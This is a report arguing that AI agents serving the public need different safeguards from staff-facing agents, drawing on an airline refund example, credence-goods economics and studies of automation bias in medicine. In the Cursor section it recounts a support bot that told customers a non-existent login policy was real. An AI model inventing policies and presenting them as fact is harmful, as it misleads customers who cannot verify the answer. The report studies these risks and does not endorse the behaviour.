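# Why AI agents that face the public need different safeguards from agents used by staff

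## How an agent for staff differs from an agent for the public

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to answer requests and can act through software tools, for example to look up a booking, change an address or issue a refund. Businesses, hospitals and public bodies use agents in two main ways. Some agents work for the organisation's own staff, who read what the agent produces and decide what to do with it. Others deal directly with customers, patients or citizens. Both kinds may have the same model, tools and written instructions. The question is whether agents that deal with the public need safeguards that agents for staff don't, and if so, which ones.

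In this report, the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use, whether or not it built the model. The recipient is the person who gets the agent's answer or is affected by its action. An internal agent sends its outputs to the deployer's staff, who decide what to do with them. A public-facing agent sends its outputs to customers, patients or citizens without staff reviewing them first.

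*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines "agent" more narrowly, as a system in which the model repeatedly plans a step, acts through a tool and observes the result. That definition would exclude a chatbot that looks up one passage and paraphrases it. The wider sense is more useful here because a wrong answer can cost someone money even when the system can only answer questions.

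"Internal" has a second meaning in AI policy, where "internal deployment" usually refers to an AI company running its own models in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes companies that give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, on the grounds that the company controls the environment and the users are employees rather than anonymous members of the public. Similar reasoning applies in an airline's call centre, where looser safeguards are tolerable because the users are known.

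### The refund agent

An airline might build an agent to handle refunds and compensation. The airline can install it in its call centre, where the agent reads the booking and advises the employee who is speaking to the passenger. Or it can put the agent in its app, where the agent answers the passenger and issues the refund itself.

*τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, includes a written airline policy that illustrates what such an agent has to get right. A passenger who complains about a cancelled flight can have a voucher worth $100 for each person on the booking, but only if the passenger holds silver or gold status, has travel insurance or flies business class. For a delay, the voucher is worth $50 per person, and the passenger must also want to change or cancel the reservation. The agent has to confirm the facts before it offers anything, and it may not bring up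 compensation unless the passenger asks. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces a related set of airline rules in which the booking system does not check whether a cancellation meets the rules, so the software won't stop a cancellation that the agent wrongly allows.

Suppose a silver member with a family of four asks what the airline owes them for a cancelled flight, and the agent misreads the membership record and answers that they get only their fare back. In the call centre, the employee sees the silver status on the screen, knows the rule, and offers the $400 voucher. A passenger who reads the same answer in the app sees nothing wrong with it and closes the chat. The agent will not raise the matter again, because the policy forbids it to volunteer compensation. If the agent had instead issued a voucher to someone who wasn't entitled to one, the airline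 would have borne the cost and had good reason to look for the error.

The agent in the app also acts on its own answers. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) points out that when an agent can change a firm's records, its errors can include incorrect refunds or cancellations as well as incorrect responses. Many of the hard cases in the paper involve ordinary requests. A customer wants an exchange if the item is in stock and a refund otherwise, or changes the payment method after the agent has proposed an action. Sometimes the agent cancels a whole order when it should cancel only one item. An employee who gets bad advice on such a request can still reconsider before acting on it.

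Delta has one AI tool for staff and another for passengers. Delta (2025) told three US senators in a letter that its reservations specialists use an AI knowledge tool to help them find answers to complex questions. Passengers have Delta Concierge, an assistant in the airline's app that can cancel an eligible flight during a chat and then submit a refund request or issue a credit, according to Delta's *More control, fewer taps*. The assistant started as a beta in October 2025 and reached every member of the airline's loyalty scheme less than a year later, according to Travolution's *Delta Air Lines rolls out AI Concierge to all SkyMiles Members*. It cancels only whole itineraries, so it does not handle the partial cancellations that are easiest to get wrong.

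Under Delta's legal terms, the passenger takes over the employee's job of checking the agent, without the employee's training or screen. In the general terms for its AI tools, Delta (2025) makes it the user's "sole responsibility" to verify what the tools produce. In the terms for the Concierge beta, Delta tells passengers more bluntly that they should not rely on its responses, and offers a way to reach a reservations specialist if they need more help.

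### How deployers already separate the two uses

Many organisations use agents with both staff and the public. Salesforce, which sells such agents, found in its own survey that 77% of customer-service teams with AI agents use them both internally and with customers. But these organisations build the two kinds differently.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. It concentrates on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Employees were the main users of 52% of these systems, external customers of 40%, and other software of the rest. Teams said they deploy inside the organisation first because errors there have less serious consequences and someone is at hand to catch them. Several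 had agents that answer requests from colleagues, with engineers able to step in or override.

In the survey, 68% of agents also take at most ten steps before a human intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Among teams that described their evaluation methods, 74% rely on human evaluation. These figures can include agents that no employee supervises as they run. The step counts measure how long an agent can run before it needs input from its user, and the user of a public-facing agent is the customer. A passenger who types "yes, cancel it" therefore counts as a human intervening, which confirms what the passenger wants but not whether the airline's rules allow it. Human evaluation included crowdsourced feedback and deliberate attempts to break the system as well as expert review, so a team could report using it even if nobody reads live answers before they go out.

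The 40% figure probably overstates the share of agents that answer the public directly. Pan and colleagues counted users as external from the builder's side, so a software company that sells an agent to a hospital could count the hospital's nurses as external customers. Fifteen of the 20 teams they interviewed served external enterprise users, and they found that even external-facing systems typically support experts who verify the output.

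For outward-facing agents, the teams restricted retrieval to chosen document stores, fixed the order of the agent's actions, and required human approval at critical steps. The longest prompts, above 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), typically belonged to client-facing agents with extensive guardrails. Fifteen of the 20 systems can work in the background, some of them overnight, which gives someone time to read the result, but nobody has that time when a voice agent is on a live call.

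Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, found a similar pattern more recently. They consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for an August 2026 report to the Australian government. Companies use flexible agents internally for coding, research and scheduling, where a person can review the output or, in the case of code, a program can test it. For high-volume external work, they use tightly scoped agents with strict guardrails. One such agent turns submitted documents into structured records. Another answers customer queries from a handbook of standard procedures, draws its answers from retrieved documents, and refuses when it finds no relevant source. Reid and colleagues write that it is not yet clear what viable uses flexible, highly autonomous agents have in external roles.

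Both accounts rest on what builders chose to tell researchers, and both describe a fast-moving market. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as fixed rates. The agreement between the two accounts still has some value, because one study ended in 2025 and the other describes mid-2026, when agents were considerably more capable. But it is better evidence of what deployers fear than of what recipients need. Reid and colleagues cite reputational risk and, in sectors such as finance, regulation as the reasons for caution. A company worried about its reputation will guard hardest against errors that make the news, and less against those that won't, such as an agent quietly withholding a $400 voucher.

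### Where the line runs

Sorting agents by who receives the output works most of the time. Three cases strain it.

The first is the call-centre employee who reads the agent's answer aloud word for word. The agent is officially internal, but if the employee is new or has another caller waiting, the passenger hears an answer that nobody has reviewed. *Introducing Caddy* describes an assistant for customer-service advisers that was designed with this problem in mind. An experienced supervisor reviews each response, and the adviser who talks to the customer sees only what the supervisor has approved.

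When a human-resources agent turns down a leave request or ranks staff for redundancy, the people affected are employees, but they are in the same position as the passenger. They have no say over the output and may not be able to see the records behind it. Worker-protection rules exist partly for people in this position. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) includes among the risks of workplace agents that responsibility becomes so spread out that workers can neither understand nor contest a decision. A language model generated most of the paper's risk scenarios, so they show what could plausibly go wrong, not how often it does.

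The last case is a tool that drafts a clinician's replies to patients. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a 16-week study in a Dutch-speaking setting, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages and started from the AI draft in 58% of them. In more than half of those, they kept no more than a tenth of the suggested text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found a near-universal need for clinicians to edit drafts before sending them in real-world pilots. If a busy clinic lets the drafts go out unread, the tool is a public-facing agent, however it is labelled. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* also makes this distinction. It supports a trial in which a clinician reviews and edits every draft, but treats unreviewed advice on treatment as a different use.

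The cases differ in whether a competent person with authority can review the agent's output before it takes effect. That person must be able to recognise a wrong answer, which the new call-centre employee may not be able to do, and must have the power to overrule the agent, which the worker facing redundancy lacks. The review must also happen while the message is still a draft or the refund still a proposal. Experiments on automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated output in place of one's own checking) have found that an employee who meets all these conditions can still let errors through, but such an employee at least has the opportunity to catch them.

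By this distinction, a single product can be both public-facing and internal. Suppose the airline lets its app agent pay refunds of up to $200 unaided but requires an employee to approve larger ones. The agent is then public-facing for the small refunds and close to internal for the large ones, so the airline needs to consider the two separately even though passengers see one chat window.

### The argument

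The case for different safeguards rests on four premises about what changes when the employee drops out.

1. Recipients outside the organisation can check less of what the agent tells them than its staff can.
2. They rely on the answer anyway.
3. When the answer is wrong, the loss lands on them.
4. Anyone can reach a public-facing agent, including people who mean to misuse it.

Therefore the safeguards around a public-facing agent must do what the employee did.

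In the refund example, the employee did several jobs, most of them unnoticed. A good employee knew the rules well enough to recognize an odd answer, and asked the passenger the question that the agent had left out. The same employee might refuse a refund to a caller whose story did not match the booking, or reopen the case when the passenger called back to complain. An airline that moves the agent into its app needs another way to do each of these jobs, and software can do some of them. For example, a booking system that blocked ineligible cancellations would catch certain errors more reliably than a tired employee.

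Agents that face the public need different safeguards from agents used by staff, but those safeguards need not be stricter on every point. Of the deployed systems for which Pan and colleagues have data, 69% retrieve confidential or sensitive information. An internal agent that can read all the personnel files may need tighter limits on its access than a public chatbot that reads only published fare rules.

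The argument also assumes that employees check the agent's answers. If call-centre staff pass on the answers without checking them, a passenger who moves from the phone to the app loses less protection than the argument implies, and the call centre's own agent needs better safeguards than it has.

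## Whether the person who gets the answer can check it

To check an agent's answer, a person needs some knowledge of the subject, access to the records and rules behind the answer, and time to compare them. They also need a reason to doubt the answer, or they won't check it. The call-centre employee in the refund example usually has all of this, but the passenger who asks the app the same question has much less.

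The most obvious difference between staff and the public is knowledge, though it may not be the most important. An employee who has handled a few hundred cancellations knows that silver members can have a voucher. In some fields outsiders can't close this knowledge gap. Reid and colleagues note that in law only a qualified practitioner can assess an agent's output. Airline refunds are simpler, and most passengers could follow the compensation rule if somebody showed it to them.

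A passenger may never notice a mistake in an airline agent's answer. An employee can check the answer against the booking, the membership record and the internal policy. The passenger has only a confirmation email and whatever the airline publishes, so even an expert in contract law could not tell which record the agent read or how it interpreted that record.

Checking also takes an employee less time per answer, because employees reuse what they learn. Suppose it takes an hour to learn the compensation rules. An employee who then handles 5,000 calls has spent less than a second per call on learning them, and the airline paid for the hour. A passenger spends the whole hour on one answer. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and a wrong answer costs $400, even a perfect check is worth only $8 on average, so a sensible passenger won't spend an hour on it. Across 500,000 passengers, that $8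 adds up to $4 million, which would pay for a lot of checking if someone did it once on everyone's behalf. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes a similar point about scientific papers. An author only has to set out an argument clearly once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to do that work separately, so saving each reader a little effort adds up.

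*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) formally models a worker who can either do a task or hand it to an AI system. A worker who hands it over has to pay to use the system, check its output, and redo the task whenever the check finds an error. In the model, a small change in the worker's ability or the system's can make the worker switch abruptly from checking the output to accepting it unchecked. The model fits the employee well but fits the passenger badly, because the passenger cannot redo the task. A passenger who works out that the agent is wrong still has to persuade the airline, and the app may offer no one to contact except the same agent.

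The employee also gets a reason to doubt the advice without having to look for one, because the screen contradicts it, while the passenger gets only a fluent paragraph. In a review of research, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) notes that hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce, often come with no sign that the model made them up. Reid and colleagues point out that models often misstate their confidence, so a confident or hesitant tone isn't much help either. The voucher error is even harder to suspect because it is an omission. The passenger would have to doubt a sentence about the fare to discover a voucher they had never heard of.

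### Advice as a credence good

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars to study buyers who cannot judge what they are getting. Sellers know whether a car is good and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. In Akerlof's simplest version, the quality of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price p, owners sell only cars worth p or less to them, so the average car on offer has a quality of at most p/2 and is worth at most three-quarters of p to a buyer. As a result, nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

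A buyer can at least learn a used car's quality by driving it for a while. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* (1974) restates his 1970 distinction between "search qualities", which buyers can inspect before they pay, such as the style of a dress, and "experience qualities", which they discover only by using the product, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. A seller who misdescribes a dress is likely to lose the sale when the customer sees it, but one who misdescribes tuna still makes the first sale, and the buyer's main defence is not to come back.

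Buyers can't judge the quality of some goods even after using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, named these credence goods, and car repair is the standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers still worry after they get the repaired car and the bill. The car runs again, but the customer may have paid for work that the mechanic didn't do or the car didn't need.

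A passenger using an airline's agent can see immediately whether it has booked the right date. They can find out whether a refund takes five days only by waiting. They may never find out whether the airline owed them a voucher, though an employee with the policy open can easily check that answer. Whether an answer can be checked therefore depends on who reads it. When an airline moves its agent from the call centre to the app, some answers that the reader could check immediately (search goods) become answers that the reader may never be able to check (credence goods), even though the answers themselves are the same.

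Competition puts little pressure on airlines to fix answers like these, because passengers who never learn that they lost $400 have no reason to change airlines. Akerlof also pointed out that when buyers judge by an average, most of the reward for good quality goes to sellers as a group, so an airline that spent heavily on an accurate agent might get little credit for it. Akerlof's used-car sellers know which cars are lemons, while an airline may not know which of its agent's answers are wrong. But the airline, unlike the passenger, can find out by testing the agent against its own records.

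Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code because people could verify the output in seconds. This is true of images but only partly true of chat, because a user can check a drafted party invitation that quickly but not an answer about what an airline owes a passenger. The paper's model also predicts that firms will find it profitable to deploy systems nobody verifies as the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of checking. Customer service looks like an early candidate, because the firm saves on wages while the customer gets the unchecked answers.

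### How many errors survive

A surviving error is one that nobody corrects before someone acts on it. The catch rate is the share of errors that someone notices and corrects before they do harm. A simple formula connects them:

surviving errors = interactions × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The figures in this table are illustrative and do not come from any real airline.

| Setting | Interactions | Error rate | Catch rate | Surviving errors |
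|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre | 10,000 | 2% | 70% | 60 |
| App, same volume | 10,000 | 2% | 10% | 180 |
| App, larger volume | 500,000 | 2% | 10% | 9,000 |
| App, matching the call centre's rate per interaction | 500,000 | about 0.67% | 10% | 3,000 |
| App, matching the call centre's total | 500,000 | about 0.013% | 10% | 60 |

An agent that is wrong 2% of the time makes 200 errors in 10,000 interactions. If staff catch 70% of them, they miss 60, compared with 180 for passengers who catch only 10%. An agent in an app can also handle far more conversations than a call centre can, and in 500,000 interactions those passengers would miss 9,000 errors.

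The airline would have to cut the agent's error rate to about 0.67%, or one answer in 150, to protect each passenger as well as the call centre does. It would have to cut the rate to about 0.013%, or one in 7,500, to keep the total at 60 despite the larger volume. The rate per interaction seems the fairer minimum standard, because a passenger's risk doesn't depend on how many other people use the app, and a cap on the total would penalise an airline for answering people who would otherwise have given up on hold. The total matters more for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because one correction to the agent protects everyone who uses it. Verifying either target would take a great many test conversations.

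The result depends heavily on the assumption that staff catch 70% of errors. If they catch only 30%, the app's agent can match the call centre with an error rate of about 1.6%, a modest improvement on 2%. Experiments on how often people at work follow wrong advice therefore matter a good deal to the strength of the argument.

The formula also treats all errors alike. Passengers will nearly always spot a misspelled name but hardly ever a missing voucher, so most uncorrected errors will be in answers they can't check. A single flaw can also account for many of the errors in a 2% average, because the agent can repeat the same error in conversation after conversation. If the airline changes its voucher rule on Monday and the agent goes on applying the old one, everyone the change affects gets a wrong answer until somebody notices. An employee who misreads a rule misinforms only their own callers.

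A repeated error at least offers repeated chances to find it. In the call centre, one alert employee can report the flaw and the airline can fix it for everyone. Passengers could in principle do the same, but their chances of spotting the error aren't independent, because they all lack the same internal record. If nobody outside the airline can see the new rule, the fiftieth passenger to get the wrong answer is no more likely to spot the error than the first. If each of 50 passengers instead had an independent 10% chance of spotting it, the chance that all of them would miss it would be only about 0.5%. Any passenger who did spot the error would still have to tell the airline.

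### Why complaints undercount errors

A company that relies on complaints to measure how often its agent is wrong will miss errors that customers don't notice or don't take the trouble to contest. US patients rarely contest health insurance denials, even ones that insurers count and report. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers selling plans through the federal marketplace denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and that patients appealed at least 262,982 of them, or about 0.3%. The insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials and overturned the rest.

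These denials are not chatbot errors, and the appeal rate is low partly because many denials were probably correct and because in some cases the insurer paid after receiving a new claim. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so we can't infer that a third of all denials were mistaken. But if insurers would have reversed just 1% of the denials that nobody appealed, that would be nearly 850,000 decisions, more than eight times as many as they did reverse.

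A 2023 survey that KFF cites is better evidence of what people do when they know something has gone wrong. Of insured adults who reported a problem with their insurance in the past year, one in ten had filed a formal appeal. About half of the consumers surveyed were unsure whether they had the right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

Suppose the airline's passengers behave the same way. At a 2% error rate, the agent makes 10,000 errors in 500,000 conversations. If passengers notice a tenth of these errors and complain about a tenth of those they notice, the airline receives 100 complaints. From this 0.02% complaint rate, the airline may conclude that the agent is almost never wrong, though the true error rate is a hundred times higher. If passengers complained about only 0.3% of the errors they noticed, matching the appeal rate for denied claims, the airline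 would receive three complaints. The 10% catch rate in the table therefore also seems high. Some passengers who notice an error can protect themselves by ignoring the answer, but if only the airline can fix the error, it remains uncorrected unless they contest it.

Complaints also give a skewed picture of which errors occur. The airline checks for overpayments itself, but nobody checks for vouchers that passengers should have been offered and never heard about. An airline that corrects its agent using the errors it finds could therefore unintentionally make the agent steadily less generous.

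### Expert customers and the Cursor support bot

Plenty of people outside an organisation know its business well. A retired travel agent may understand fare rules better than a new recruit in the call centre. If many recipients are experts, the public's catch rate could be much higher than 10%.

Anysphere, which makes the AI coding assistant Cursor, has such customers. Its users are mostly programmers. In April 2025 some of them found that Cursor logged them out whenever they switched between devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that when they asked customer support, an AI agent called "Sam" emailed them that the logouts were expected behaviour under a new login policy. No such policy existed, though the email, which eWeek quotes, said the product worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

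The error came to light because a user posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Even there, eWeek reports, users believed the policy and were angry about it, and some threatened to cancel. Three hours later, according to CX Network, the company corrected the error on Reddit, confirming that customers could use Cursor on as many machines as they liked. Its co-founder, Michael Truell, apologised. In a further post, reproduced in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, he traced the logouts to a bug that appeared on slow connections. The company refunded the user who had raised the issue and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

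These customers were about as technically expert as the public gets, but they couldn't check the answer because only the company knew whether it had adopted the policy. The company corrected the error quickly because the invented rule annoyed many people who shared a forum, and because someone at the company responded there. An invented rule that quietly cost each customer a few dollars might have lasted much longer.

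Anysphere's own staff can check an answer more easily than its customers can. In December 2025 Truell told a conference that the company had automated roughly 80% of its employee support tickets and had a system that answers staff questions about anything in the company (Fortune, 2025). His reported remarks don't include an error rate, so the internal system may be wrong just as often. But an employee who got the same answer about logins could ask the engineers who run the login system.

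A few experts among the public also raise the average catch rate only slightly. Suppose that 5% of the airline's passengers catch 70% of errors, as its staff do, while the rest catch 10%. The overall catch rate rises to 13%, and 8,700 errors go uncaught instead of 9,000. Expertise makes more difference where the recipient can test the answer directly. A programmer who asks a support agent for a few lines of code can run them to see whether they work, and may well be a better judge of them than the company's support staff. A company whose customers are nearly all specialists can reasonably use lighter checks on such answers, but not on answers about its own policies.

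### Personal agents as checkers

A more serious challenge to the premise is that the passenger may soon have help checking the answer. Reid and colleagues describe customers deploying their own agents, which will increasingly deal directly with companies' agents. KFF expects AI tools to help patients appeal denied claims.

A personal agent could remove much of the passenger's disadvantage. It can learn the published fare rules in seconds, so a check that would have taken the passenger an hour, for an expected saving of $8, takes almost no time. Its owner can also tell it to check everything, even without a reason to doubt the answer. It can compare the airline's answer with the published rules and the passenger's own documents, but it still can't open the airline's membership database or read the private instructions given to the airline's agent.

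Some researchers doubt that AI systems can check one another well even with the right documents. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the systems share blind spots. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that a model checking its own work can't detect the errors it makes consistently, and that even perfect checking would leave open who accepts responsibility for the result. The evidence for these doubts is thinner than the confident claims suggest. Catalini and colleagues offer an economic model, and the other paper relies on 2024 research on AI models reviewing their own output. AI models have improved a great deal since then, and a passenger's agent may run on a model from a different company than the airline's agent does. In the voucher example, a second model that could read the membership record would quite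 likely get the answer right.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested language models acting for both sides in a market for a credence good. Each customer had either a big problem or a small one, with equal odds, and only the expert knew which. The expert chose a cheap or an expensive treatment and charged for it, and the cheap treatment fixed only small problems. No transaction between an AI expert and an AI customer succeeded unless the rules required experts to solve the customer's problem. The AI experts set aggressive prices, and the AI customers distrusted them. Distrust kept these customers from being cheated but also left them without treatment. The experts could profit from cheating and had no reputation to protect, so the results are more relevant to dishonest advice than to honest mistakes. They suggest that giving the customer a capable agent is not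 enough when the expert still holds the information.

None of this work measures how often a customer's agent catches errors made by a company's agent. The rate will probably depend on what companies disclose. If the airline sent the compensation rule and the passenger's membership status along with its answer, the passenger's agent could spot the missing voucher immediately, and many passengers could spot it without an agent. If the airline sends only the answer, even a very capable personal agent has to trust that the airline got the rule and the membership status right.

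## How far staff and the public rely on wrong answers

The 70% catch rate in the airline example is partly a guess about how staff behave, because an employee who has stopped reading the membership record will pass on a wrong answer just as the app would. Researchers have studied this behaviour for decades, first in aviation and later in medicine, and have found that staff often fail to catch wrong answers.

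### Automation bias, complacency and warranted trust

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, uses Mosier and colleagues' definition of automation bias. People who show the bias use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which means they rely on the system's output instead of examining the evidence themselves.

The bias can lead to an error of commission, in which a person follows wrong automated advice. The employee makes this error by relying on the agent's answer and telling a silver member that they get only their fare back. The bias can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. If the agent doesn't warn that the airline has already refunded a booking, an employee may refund it again without checking the payment history.

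Complacency is a failure to monitor the system closely enough. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. A call-centre employee who is listening to a passenger, typing notes and glancing at the agent's advice works in these conditions. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention, and found both in experts as well as beginners.

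Relying on an agent may be sensible, though, if it is nearly always right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes over-reliance from trust and notes that people usually over-rely without meaning to. An employee may distrust the agent in general and still follow it when busy.

Whether it is sensible to rely on an answer without checking it depends on how long the check would take. An employee paid $30 an hour can compare the answer with the membership record in about a minute. That costs the airline 50 cents, far less than the $8 that a perfect check is worth on average, so skipping it is over-reliance. A passenger who would need an hour can reasonably skip the check. Strictly, this passenger may not be showing automation bias, since the agent's answer has not replaced any check they could reasonably have made.

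Some researchers put a number on reliance by asking people for an estimate, showing them the system's advice, and asking again. They then calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose an employee thinks the airline owes a passenger $400, the agent's figure is $200, and the employee settles on $300. The employee has moved halfway, so the weight given to the advice is 0.5. Ignoring the advice would score 0 and adopting it completely would score 1. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes moving halfway as generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. It cites research in which people moved only about 30% of the way on average, and a study of general practitioners who moved about 54% of the way towards an AI system's estimate of cancer risk.

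People don't look especially gullible on this measure. But an average weight can hide how far they rely on wrong answers. An employee who moves halfway towards every answer, right or wrong, gets the same score as one who adopts half the answers and rejects the other half for good reasons.

### Physicians with training in AI

Physicians trained in the weaknesses of language models should be among the employees best able to reject wrong answers. Qazi and colleagues tested such physicians between June and August 2025 in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors from several institutions in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

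Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual resources. Half the doctors could see the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

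Doctors offered unaltered ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% on average, and doctors offered advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the second. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary of the trial for practising doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, which was optional.

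These averages understate the effect of the planted errors, because half the cases in the second group had none. If the doctors did as well on those error-free cases as the unaltered group did, they would have put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with errors, a large drop from 90.5%. They would still have resisted the wrong advice, or never read it, in most of those cases.

The design probably makes the effect of wrong advice look larger than it was. The comparison group had correct advice, so part of the gap may be help that the second group missed rather than harm from the errors. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two. All the doctors in the study by Qazi and colleagues had AI training, so the results show that the 20 hours weren't enough, but not whether they did any good.

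Reviewers of older research disagree about training. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies and listed training among the measures that reduce the bias. Both could be right, since a measure can reduce a bias without preventing it. *Check the box!*, which is about AI in hiring, describes a flight simulation in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than the control group.

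A later trial varied what physicians saw alongside the model's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Physicians had to be registered in Pakistan and have at least 10 hours of training on language models, according to the trial's entry on the clinical-trials site DecenTrialz. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The rating was based on scores from three models from different families.

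Doctors who had these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be very small or as large as the whole loss in the earlier trial. The result fits an older finding by Goddard and colleagues that showing an updated confidence level next to each piece of advice reduces automation bias.

Such cues may help less elsewhere, for two reasons. First, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice, and three other models could be expected to disagree with many of them. If models tend to make the same natural errors, the light could be green when the advice is wrong. Second, the doctors could act on a red light because they had the case in front of them and knew enough medicine to work out another diagnosis. A passenger who saw a red light beside the words "fare only" would know that the answer might be wrong, but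 not that it left out a voucher.

### Scepticism about good advice

Employees also reject correct advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance across systems in which people work with AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on difficult cases, with or without access to a language model. Access made no significant difference to their diagnostic reasoning. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only conventional resources, so those with access evidently left much useful advice unused.

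Physicians both follow wrong advice and ignore right advice. These mistakes have the same cause if physicians can't easily tell right advice from wrong, and in that case an employee's general attitude to the agent matters less than we might expect.

The airline example shows that scepticism alone achieves little. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time gives 200 wrong answers and 9,800 right ones in 10,000 conversations. An employee who rejects one answer in ten at random stops 20 of the wrong answers but also rejects 980 right ones. To stop 70% of the errors this way, the employee would have to reject 7,000 answers, nearly all of them correct, which would leave the agent of little use. So even if employees are sceptical, that isn't enough to support the argument. To protect passengers, employees must be able to tell which answers to doubt, and that takes knowledge of the booking and the rules.

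### What experience adds

Comparing beginners with experts in the same job gives a rough idea of how much that knowledge helps. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

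| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

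A manager who looked only at days when the system worked would conclude that beginners with AI are as good as experts with AI. An airline could make the same mistake in its call centre. If new recruits using the agent handle ordinary calls as well as veterans do, the airline may stop paying for veterans and not realise it needs them until the agent starts misreading membership records.

The figures in the table probably understate everyday performance. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the study measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a real product. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later cases. Users might soon stop trusting a real product with that error rate.

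The opening run of ten correct suggestions, however, is quite realistic. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time has an 82% chance of getting its first ten answers right. A new employee will usually see dozens of correct answers before the first wrong one, and by then could reasonably have stopped checking.

Rosbach and colleagues found a much smaller effect with a different method. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to do it again two weeks later with an AI system's estimates on display. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing its wrong advice. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

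This 7% can't be compared directly with the figures in the table. It counts only correct judgements that the advice overturned, while Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong rating radiologists gave after a wrong suggestion. Rosbach's experts had also judged each image once without help before seeing the advice. The call-centre employee rarely gets to do this, because the agent's answer is on the screen before they have thought about the question.

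Rosbach and colleagues also found that pathologists relied less on the system if they were more experienced or more confident in their unaided estimates. They cite a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder, which similarly found that less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when a decision-support system disagreed. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, limiting the time for each image did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

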